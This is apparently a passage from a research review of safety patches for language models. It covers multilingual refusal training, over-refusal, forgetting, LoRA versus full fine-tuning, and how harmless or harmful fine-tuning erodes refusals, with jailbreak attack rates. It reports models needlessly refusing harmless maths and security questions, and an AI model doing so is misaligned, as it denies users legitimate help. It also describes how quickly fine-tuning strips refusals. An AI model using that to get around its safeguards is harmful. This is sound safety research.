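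where y_s is the safe answer, y_u the unsafe one, and |y| the number of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, G was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Their method, called MPO, trains the model to make the gap in each target language match the English gap in a frozen copy:

loss = (β G_target − G_English)²

A second term keeps the model's internal signals for English prompts close to their original values. In principle, a fixed goal could limit over-refusal, because widening the gap beyond the English level does not lower the loss. However, the gap covers only safety-related questions, and the loss does not directly reward helpful answers to harmless prompts in the target languages.

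With 100 questions translated into six languages, MPO cut Llama's average ASR on MultiJail, the test set from the Self-Defence study, from 31.91% to 5.98%. GPT-4o judged the answers. Zhao and colleagues counted every response except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, so an off-target answer in Swahili raised the original model's ASR even if it was harmless. If the training turned such answers into refusals, the ASR would fall without preventing any harm.

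That may partly explain why Neuwinger and colleagues found no benefit when they tested the published MPO model on MultiJail. Using their own judge, they measured an average ASR outside English of 3.9% for the MPO model and 3.3% for the original Llama. Scores on ordinary multilingual benchmarks hardly fell after MPO, but those benchmarks are a poor measure of over-refusal.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset for 12 European languages. Every example has a harmful prompt, a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. The evaluation covers attack success, toxic text, general knowledge and fluency, but not refusals of borderline benign prompts.

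Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on a published RefusEU model trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found an average attack success rate of 0.0% outside English. The test included Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which were in the RefusEU data. The model may have learned an unusually general sense of harm, or it may refuse many requests in any language, including harmless ones. Results on harmful prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, so refusals of harmless requests need to be counted too.

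*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes training that targets the parts of a model that handle safety in several languages at once. It reports refusal rates close to the original model's on XSTest and on general tasks in several languages. This is encouraging, but XSTest is in English, and general tasks seldom sound dangerous. Olmo's over-refusal also hardly changed on English matched pairs, but it rose steeply in other languages. Results on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, written in the newly trained languages, would be much more convincing.

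### What happens after a patch in only one language?

All the over-refusal results so far come from training on many languages together. A developer who finds a safety gap in Swahili may patch only Swahili, and the side effects could be quite different. The patch would contain far fewer examples, so it might change the model less. But without other languages in the safety data, the model could more easily learn to refuse requests because they are in Swahili.

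The closest experiments measured only safety, not refusals of harmless requests. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on translated safety data in one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language reduced harmful answers only in high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language helped in almost no language. They attribute the weak effect of low-resource training to the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining, which would leave the model unable to learn much from safety data in those languages.

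Krasnodębska and colleagues got much better transfer with Llama 3.1. They started with a version already modified to remove its refusals, then trained it using DPO on 2,889 pairs in a single language. Training in English alone cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average ASR across the 12 languages from 59.4% to 2.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it cut the average from 67.9% to 5.1%, but the rate in Slovenian was still 19.8%. Two safety classifiers labeled the answers, and GPT-4o-mini resolved disagreements.

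They also trained the smaller model separately on each of the other languages. Training in French transferred well to other languages, while training in Latvian or Lithuanian transferred worst. This resembles Ivanova's finding that signals from languages with weak safety behaviour have little effect in other languages.

Neither study patched a model that still had its safety training. Shen and colleagues began with a base model, and Krasnodębska and colleagues may have mostly restored refusals that Llama had learned earlier. A model that already refuses harmful requests in English and needs patching only in Swahili might react differently.

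No published experiment appears to patch one language in an intact chat model and then measure over-refusal in that language and others. A useful experiment would fine-tune three copies of a model. The first would train on Swahili refusals and harmless Swahili prompts on the same topics, the second on the same refusals and ordinary Swahili conversations, and the third on the ordinary conversations alone. Researchers could then compare how often each copy refuses borderline but harmless prompts in Swahili, in a related language such as Zulu, and in English. If only the second copy refused many more harmless prompts in Swahili, the likely cause would be the lack of harmless training prompts on the same topics as the refusals. If the first copy did too, the model's limited understanding of Swahili would be a more plausible explanation.

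## Does a patch make the model worse at ordinary work?

A patch can make a model much worse at ordinary work, but it doesn't have to. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B only on jailbreak prompts with safe answers. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 54.5 to 9.3 when training changed all the weights, but only to 53.5 with LoRA. A low score may mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but refuses to use it.

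### How new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because all of a model's abilities depend on the same weights. For a single small training step, the damage is easy to calculate. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A step on new data subtracts η times the new gradient from the weights, where η is the learning rate. The loss on the old task then becomes

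L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η g_old · g_new

where θ stands for the weights, and g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step helps the old task too. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. If they are at right angles, it hardly changes.

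A model with two weights, a = 1 and b = 0.5, shows how this works. For the old task the model outputs a + b, and the correct output is 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the old loss is 0.125 and its gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), because raising either weight would lower the loss. For the new task the model outputs a alone, and the correct output is 0, which gives a gradient of (1, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is −0.5. A training step on the new task with η = 0.1 lowers a to 0.9. The formula predicts that the old loss will rise by 0.05, and it actually rises by 0.055.

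Suppose the new task instead required a and b to be equal. Its gradient would be (0.5, −0.5), and the dot product with the old task's gradient would be zero. The step would change a to 0.95 and b to 0.55, so a + b would stay at 1.5 and the old task would be unaffected.

The formula leaves out the curvature of the old loss, which accounts for the missing 0.005. Curvature matters most when the model has already learned the old task well, because g_old is then close to zero. If training starts from a = b = 1, the old loss is zero, and one step towards a = 0 raises it by only 0.005. Ten steps reduce a to 0.35 and raise the old loss to 0.21, more than 40 times as much. Small changes to a well-trained model may therefore do little harm, with the harm growing faster than the size of the change.

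The two-weight model could have learned both tasks, with a = 0 and b = 2. Training on the new task alone never reaches these values because nothing in the new data changes b. Replay, which mixes in examples of the old task, would fix this. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple model that mixes an old and a new behaviour. With only new examples, the SFT loss is lowest when the old behaviour has a probability of zero, even though the model could represent that behaviour perfectly. But this simple model has no prompts, so it can't refuse one prompt and answer another as a language model can.

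How much a patch harms ordinary work depends on how similarly the model treats ordinary and harmful prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* found that the gradients from ordinary requests had little in common with those from harmful ones. This suggests that a patch should do less damage to the model's mathematics or coding than to its responses to borderline benign prompts.

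### Lost, or only out of reach?

A patched model that scores lower on a task may still have the ability to do it. As Chen, Razin and colleagues summarise in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that a language model has to work out from the prompt which task to do, and that fine-tuning can bias it towards the new one. In their account, the old ability is still there, and a carefully chosen prompt can bring it back. A patched model might, for instance, treat a chemistry exercise it could still solve as a harmful request.

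*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar puzzle. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on only ten examples lowered its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. It seems implausible that ten examples could erase what a model had learned from about 100,000. The paper calls such losses spurious forgetting, and brief training on a few old examples can reverse them.

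In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) investigated what hides the old knowledge. They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on facts about new people. When the new answers overlapped only with group B's, recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never appeared again, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both groups' answers, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

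Their explanation is that the old facts move together inside the model. In a simplified version, the hidden state h of an old fact changes at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −α δ

where α is the share of internal features that all facts have in common and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. The rate is the same for every old fact. The shift makes the new answers more likely everywhere, but it preserves the differences between the old facts, so subtracting it makes them available again. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly, and these cause the lasting loss.

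Refusals are even more alike than the answers in this experiment, so a patch might cause a large common shift that hides many abilities at once. Those abilities may also be less likely to recover. In the experiment, the shift shrank because it interfered with learning a different answer for each new person. A patch that pairs every prompt with the same stock refusal gives the model no such differences to learn, so only the harmless examples in the mix could reverse the shift. However, Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than refusals, and nobody appears to have tested these predictions.

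### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) preserves old abilities better than SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same level of success on the new task, the RL models did better on the old ones. The best predictor of forgetting was

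E[ KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ]

which is the average, over prompts x from the new task, of how far the model's answer probabilities π have moved from the original ones π₀. A curve based on this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

RL tends to keep this distance small because it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, whereas SFT can train the model towards answers it would almost never write. But SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting. For the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to its existing outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

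Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap between SFT and RL when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. SFT on a larger model's answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests, including mathematics and two safety tests, by 38.5 points. RL raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. The researchers attribute the difference to RL's use of on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trains. SFT also caused little forgetting when they sampled new answers from the model before each pass through the data. Sampling answers once, before training began, was not enough to keep forgetting low.

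The training settings may matter as much as the method. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the MMLU experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then matched RL on MMLU with essentially no loss on the other tests. In a tool-use experiment, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by about one point but preserved nine points on the old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then learned less of the new task. Joshi and colleagues probably avoided this in part by using smaller batches, which allow more training steps in the same number of passes through the data.

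On-policy training still had an advantage on the hardest task, questions from the American bar exam. When tuned for the best balance between learning and forgetting, SFT gained 23.3 points on these questions and lost 9.9 on the old tests. An on-policy method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the correct answer, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. So badly tuned SFT can greatly exaggerate the difference between the methods, but some difference can remain even with good tuning.

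There is less agreement about why on-policy training helps. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked at attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. An RL model still used about 68% of the heads the original model relied on, compared with 52% for an SFT model, even though the RL model's answer probabilities had shifted further. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured this shift on old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. The Rojas Nunez result also comes from one small model, and the RL run started from the SFT model rather than the original.

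*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a simple mathematical model. Even correct training answers have a particular style, and learning that style can disturb decisions the language model used to get right. In the mathematical model, RL avoids this because it rewards every correct answer equally, whatever its style.

On-policy data can also improve replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a series of tasks, and the model's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. Adding the model's own answers to a sample of earlier prompts reduced the drop to 2.29 points with a 1% sample and 0.65 points with a 10% sample. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying ordinary stored answers.

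None of these experiments trained a model to refuse. The closest evidence comes from Xue and colleagues. Their Llama model refused almost all school math problems after SFT with general conversations, but none after RL with the same data.

### Safety data with and without general data

Neuwinger and colleagues directly tested whether general instruction data protects a model's abilities during safety training. They trained base models on their multilingual safety data alone, and also trained two of them, both Apertus models, on a mix of that data and general instruction data. About half of the safety examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers, so even the runs without general data didn't teach the models only to refuse.

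The table gives the results after SFT. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests instruction following. The last column shows how often the models refused 750 harmless questions about computer security.

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Security questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, base | 60.1 | 49.9 | 16.6 | – |
| Safety data only | 52.6 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 38.7% |
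| Safety and general data | 59.1 | 45.2 | 67.8 | 4.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, base | 54.1 | 67.6 | 15.5 | 44.1% |
| Safety data only | 63.4 | 66.8 | 67.3 | 66.6% |
| Safety and general data | 57.7 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 5.2% |

Training on safety data alone lowered Apertus-8B's MMLU score by 7.5 points, while mixing in general data limited the drop to one point. On IFEval, the model trained without general data scored 21 points lower than the one trained with it, but 30 points higher than the base model. The 21-point gap reflects less training in following instructions, not a loss of that ability.

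Apertus-v1.5-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 5.7 points higher on MMLU and 8.8 points higher on GSM8K without general data than with it. The other base models also did well without general data. Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3.5 stayed within half a point of their starting scores on MMLU and gained about five points on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.7 points on MMLU and stayed about the same on GSM8K. Apertus-8B was the only one of the five to lose more than a point on either test.

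A loss of ability can go unnoticed in base models, though, because any training in the question-and-answer format tends to raise their test scores. The runs with general data also used several times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing in that data.

The clearest benefit of adding general data to the training was that both Apertus models refused far fewer harmless security questions. XSTest wouldn't have revealed this, because Apertus-8B refused less than 1% of the harmless questions in that test with or without general data. Refusing security questions makes a model less useful for ordinary work, such as helping a programmer with network scanning or password storage, even if the model's knowledge is intact.

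### When the general data cause the loss

Finished chat models have more ability to lose than base models. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned four of them on the full mix, and all four got worse at mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the largest drop on GSM8K, from 84.0 to 67.9, and later training with DPO raised its score only to 68.5. Its MMLU score fell from 72.0 to 65.2 after SFT, while its IFEval score rose from 74.9 to 78.9.

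The researchers suggest that the quality of the general data may explain the larger losses in mathematics. Their results for Olmo-3-7B support the idea that this data, rather than the refusals, caused much of the damage. They trained both the finished chat version of that model and an earlier version that had only been through its developer's supervised fine-tuning.

| Olmo-3-7B version | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | BBH |
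|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's SFT only | 62.9 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 66.7 |
| The same, after the safety mix | 60.5 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 67.1 |
| Finished chat model | 67.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 58.5 |
| The same, after the safety mix | 60.6 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 67.5 |

The two versions started with very different scores and ended with almost the same ones. The general data came from Dolci, the collection that Olmo's developer had used for the model's own SFT. The safety mix therefore seems to have returned the finished model roughly to its state after SFT and undone much of its later training. It even reversed the drop on BBH. The earlier version had already been trained on this kind of data, and it lost only 2.4 points on MMLU and 1.1 on GSM8K. Those smaller losses are probably a better guide to how much the refusals hurt performance, although they come from a single run and there is no control run on the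 general data alone.

Llama may have lost more because the general data were less like its own answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on answers from Qwen3-32B, and Gemma-3-12B got worse on many more tests than Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B scored higher than even the RL models on one difficult science test. But Gemma may also have had more ability to lose, because it had already been through chat training and Qwen3-14B was a base model.

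Adding ordinary conversations to a patch can protect abilities that training on refusals would otherwise damage. But it can also teach the model to give worse answers than before, so developers have to choose the conversations carefully.

### Refusal training with LoRA

Mou and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out general data. They used about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types, each with a safe answer written by GPT-4. This is much closer to the size of a patch than the roughly 409,000 safety examples Neuwinger and colleagues used. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT. The ASR is for one answer per prompt on the WildJailbreak test, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

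| Training | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 | 18.3% |
| All weights, safety data only | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 | 0.05% |
| All weights, safety and general data | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 | 15.3% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 | 0.45% |

LoRA reduced the attack success rate almost as much as full fine-tuning on the same data, and scores on the other tests hardly fell. Full fine-tuning on that data alone made the MMLU score collapse. Adding general data prevented the collapse, but most of the jailbreaks still worked.

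The benefit was smaller in some other models. With LoRA, Mistral-7B fell from 56.8 to 53.4 on MMLU and from 6.55 to 6.20 out of 10 on its average conversation grade. Qwen2.5-14B lost about two points on MMLU and four on MATH-500, but the MATH-500 drop could be chance because the test has only 500 problems.

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage by the direction of the weight change, much as in the two-weight example. Let V₀ contain the input directions to which a layer's original weights respond most strongly, and V_Δ those to which the change responds most strongly. The change should interfere little with existing abilities if

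V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

so that the two sets of directions are nearly at right angles. The largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. LoRA also changed the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, although its weight changes were larger in most layers. This resembles the detector for unsafe requests that Jain and colleagues found.

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have an overlap of about 0.016, so almost any change unrelated to the original weights would have a low overlap. The high overlap with full fine-tuning is more informative because it suggests that this training altered directions the model was already using.

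Mou and colleagues also tested a series of patches by dividing the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and training on one group after another. With LoRA, Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.75% and finally 1.5%. Its MMLU score ended at 53.7, less than a point below where it began, while the average grade for its conversations fell from 7.43 to 7.39, 7.22 and 7.16. With DPO on all the weights, MMLU stayed steady for two rounds and then dropped to 44.7 in the third, so a developer who tested only the first patch would have missed the problem. The two runs differ in both training method and use of LoRA, so it is hard to say which prevented the drop.

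These tests don't show that LoRA avoids over-refusal, because Mou and colleagues didn't report refusal rates for borderline benign prompts. MMLU scores can't replace those rates, as *PatchBench* showed with other kinds of patch.

### Refusals that look like lost ability

Llama scored 9.3 on MMLU after full fine-tuning on safety data, well below the 25 or so expected from guessing among four options. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, as ChatGPT apparently did when Deng and colleagues trained it only on refusals. Mou and colleagues read the answers of models given full safety fine-tuning and found that the models often refused harmless instructions.

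A simple formula shows how far refusals could explain the losses. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

S = (1 − r) a

If Llama was as accurate as before on the questions it answered, it must have refused 83% of the MMLU questions, 29% of the mathematics problems and 3% of the programming tasks. The high figure for MMLU is plausible because many of its questions are about medicine, law or security. Mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous, so part of that loss may be a real loss of ability, but refusals could also explain it, since Xue and colleagues' model refused almost all of its mathematics problems. Without a count of refusals on each test, we can't distinguish refusals from lost ability.

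The answer format can also affect the score. Mou and colleagues counted an MMLU answer as correct only if it began with the right option, so a correct answer after an introductory sentence would have scored zero. This may be why training with general data raised Llama's score from 54.5 to 63.4, since the 12,000 examples are unlikely to have taught it that much new knowledge.

In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the forgetting appeared on tests where the model had to write out an answer, such as programming and mathematics. Scores on tests with fixed answer options, including MMLU, stayed fairly stable. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing answers in the right form. If researchers run MMLU by only comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each option, they can't detect over-refusal.

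Some of the lower scores do look like lost ability rather than needless refusals. When Apertus-8B was trained with DPO on its own answers after SFT on safety data alone, its refusal rate on harmless security questions fell from 38.7% to 2.4%. Its MMLU score still fell further, from 52.6 to 47.0, and its IFEval score fell from 46.8 to 39.2. If needless refusals had caused the low MMLU score, it should have recovered once the model refused less.

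A researcher can separate the two causes by counting refusals and badly formatted answers on every benchmark, then checking whether the model still gives the correct option a high probability. The researcher can also train the model briefly on a few ordinary examples. If the score recovers quickly, the ability was probably hidden rather than lost, and the developer can restore it with little training, though users will get worse results until then.

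### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and training them to do this often makes them less safe. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training afterwards restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of the two safety datasets used in that experiment, the one that improved safety more also harmed general ability more.

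*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance J from the original weights θ₀ to the safety-trained weights θ:

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), if this is positive, and zero otherwise

This definition leaves open whether there is any tax. The survey, by contrast, defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Evidence from ordinary chat and base models doesn't support such a strong claim. Qwen3.5, trained on safety data alone, improved on all four general tests that Neuwinger and colleagues ran, and Llama lost almost nothing when trained with LoRA.

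Later work has tried to lower the safety tax in several ways. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one approach freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. Another uses shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples, which gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. This result is surprising, since one might expect short examples to teach the model to reason less. *SAVeR²* first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then trains it with RL on prompts of moderate difficulty, using several automatically checked rewards.

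A patch may reduce a reasoning model's performance less than these results suggest. *Safety Tax* studied models that had lost much of their safety and needed broad retraining, while a model that already refuses most harmful requests might need only a small change. The LoRA results don't show whether this is true, because Mou and colleagues tested only ordinary chat models.

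## Can a patch erode earlier safety training?

A patch can weaken refusals that a model learned earlier, but the ordinary conversations mixed into the patch are more likely to cause this than the new refusals are. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes small models comply with more harmful requests. When the training also includes many refusals, most measures of safety improve, though a few get worse. Lost refusals also seem easy to restore. There is less evidence about the effects of applying one patch after another.

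### Why refusals are easy to lose

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* showed that this holds even for base models, which have had no safety training. On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I cannot fulfill", the rates fell to 5.4% and 2.7%.

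Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens of an answer. To find out whether it does, the researchers took a harmful answer y to each request x and compared the chat model with its base model at every position k:

KL( π_chat(·|x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(·|x, y_<k) )

Here y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the KL divergence measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ. The predictions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. If a model with this weakness does not refuse at the start of an answer, it will often go on to give the harmful content.

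The usual training mostly teaches a model to refuse at the start of an answer. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rarely start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so it never gets a low score for one.

A simple calculation shows why this makes refusals fragile. Suppose an answer opens with a refusal with probability q and is then always safe, while a share a of all other answers is harmful. The chance of a harmful answer is

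P(harmful) = (1 − q) a

If a is 50%, a drop in q from 99% to 90% raises the chance of a harmful answer from 0.5% to 5%. A modest change in the probabilities of a few opening tokens thus makes harmful answers ten times as common.

Harmless fine-tuning could cause such a drop, because helpful answers rarely open with a refusal and training on each one makes other openings slightly more likely. Training directly against refusals removes them very quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful answers, the first few tokens produced the largest gradients, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Harmless examples should have a weaker effect, since the model is already likely to answer harmless requests helpfully.

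### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how harmless training in nine languages affects model safety. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 ordinary English questions with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and had Gemini translate them into the other eight languages. They then fine-tuned six small chat models with LoRA, with three runs for each language. Including longer runs and variants, they produced 351 fine-tuned models.

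Each model responded to the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, both in English and in its fine-tuning language. The benchmark's judge model, a version of Mistral 7B, labeled each response as compliant or not.

The researchers also varied the strength of the training by changing the constant s that multiplies LoRA's addition to the weights, giving W + sBA. They compared s = 2 with s = 8. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the three smallest models complied with, averaged over three training runs. Each cell gives the rate before fine-tuning, after training with s = 2, and after separate training with s = 8.

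| Model | Fine-tuning language | Requests in English | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% / 44.1% / 65.5% | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% / 36.8% / 72.0% | 17.7% / 42.5% / 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% / 44.8% / 76.8% | 16.6% / 43.3% / 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% / 35.0% / 38.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% / 42.1% / 49.5% | 13.2% / 25.9% / 25.8% |
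| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% / 43.0% / 50.5% | 23.0% / 25.3% / 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% / 66.8% / 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% / 68.6% / 72.5% | 65.7% / 47.9% / 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% / 46.0% / 36.5% | 42.3% / 12.6% / 4.8% |

With the stronger setting, Gemma complied with more than twice as many harmful English requests as before, whichever of these languages it was trained in. Llama changed less, and English training hardly affected it. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests, but it had little safety in English to begin with. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it had probably become worse at answering requests of any kind.

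The three larger models (3 to 4 billion parameters) generally changed less, but there were exceptions. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. English training barely changed its behaviour in English, and training in other languages mostly made it comply with fewer English requests. A developer who tested this model only in English would probably have missed the problem.

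Shallow refusals may explain part of this pattern. Portuguese answers open in Portuguese, so training on them should weaken Portuguese refusals most. But shallow refusals don't explain why strong training in Hindi raised the smaller Gemma model's compliance by 47 points in English and only 25 in Hindi.

The size of the change inside a model poorly predicted how much safety it lost. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rates.

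### The result depends on when and how one tests

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the number of passes through the training data also matters. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They used four LoRA settings and tested the models after each of five passes, which gave them 400 versions. Llama Guard 3 judged each version's answers to 1,840 harmful requests.

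The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. At the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest Llama model gave more harmful answers on average. The final versions usually did best on the new task, so a developer would be most likely to release them.

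This fits the multilingual experiment, where the safety changes were largest after one pass and smaller after three. A test halfway through training may therefore overstate the loss in the finished model. It could also understate the risk of a patch, since a developer may stop training early to limit over-refusal.

Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Two of the datasets had answers of only a letter or a word, and after training on them the Qwen models sometimes answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Llama Guard also agreed poorly with the SORRY-Bench judge on models fine-tuned with general instructions, where such short replies are unlikely. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while the SORRY-Bench judge checks for compliance, so the choice of judge can change the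 conclusion.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals considerably, but it doesn't always. The main results of both studies come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

### Does this carry over to training on refusals?

A patch trains the model to refuse more, but it may also weaken earlier safety training because most patches include ordinary conversations, often many more of them than refusals. In the past-tense experiment, there was a weak hint that the GPT-3.5 Turbo copy trained on the most ordinary conversations answered more direct requests than before.

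The refusals in a patch also cover only the patched class. If they are all in Swahili, no example directly trains the model to refuse a plain harmful request in English, while every ordinary English conversation makes a helpful opening slightly more likely. In the formula above, q could then rise for Swahili requests and fall for English ones.

Neuwinger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured several kinds of safety before and after training on refusals in 44 languages. Their training was much broader than a patch and consisted mostly of general instructions. The table shows each chat model before training, after SFT and after direct preference optimization (DPO). The attack success rate (ASR) is based on one answer per prompt in 60 languages, which GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B judged. PolyTox measures toxic text in several languages, and lower scores are better.

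| Model | ASR | PolyTox |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 4.7 → 11.7 → 5.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 7.8 → 9.4 → 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.4 → 6.7 → 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 7.0 → 7.0 → 5.7 |

After SFT, Apertus-8B gave far fewer harmful answers, but its toxicity score more than doubled. DPO reversed most of that rise. Llama's score also rose after SFT, from 4.4 to 6.7, and DPO lowered it only to 6.1. Olmo's score didn't rise at any stage.

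Apertus-8B also began to answer some plain harmful questions in English. It gave harmful answers to none of XSTest's 200 harmful questions before SFT and to 3.0% of them, or about six, afterward. If all the changes went in that direction, chance would produce such a result only about 3% of the time. Its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions fell from 8.0% to 0.4%, so SFT seems to have made the model less cautious about both harmful and harmless short questions in English.

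The general instructions are a more likely cause of these losses than the refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained the Apertus-8B base model on safety data alone, its PolyTox score fell from 45.9 to 3.2. With general instructions added, it fell only to 14.4. Apertus-v1.5 showed the same pattern, ending at 3.7 without the general instructions and 9.6 with them. The Apertus-8B chat model scored 11.7 after SFT on the same mix, close to the base model's 14.4. The mix may therefore have overwritten part of the developer's later training, as it seems to have done with Olmo's mathematics.

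However, this comparison is imperfect because the models trained on safety data alone also refused many more harmless questions about computer security. If the same over-refusal kept them from continuing toxic text, it partly explains their low toxicity scores.

### Did Olmo become less safe in Amharic?

Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, the only increase among 177 comparisons (59 languages in each of three models). This would be a clear case of lost safety training if Olmo had been refusing harmful Amharic requests and then stopped.

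The original rate may reflect poor Amharic rather than refusals. A model that barely understands the language may give a useless answer to a harmful request, which counts as safe. Training on about 400,000 examples, some of them in Amharic, could have made its answers more relevant and therefore more harmful. Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning in a language increased compliance in that language more when more text in it was available online. The rank correlations were 0.84 and 0.70 in their 1-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma models, though they cover only nine languages. This fits the idea that a model has to know a language fairly well before it can comply with harmful requests in it.

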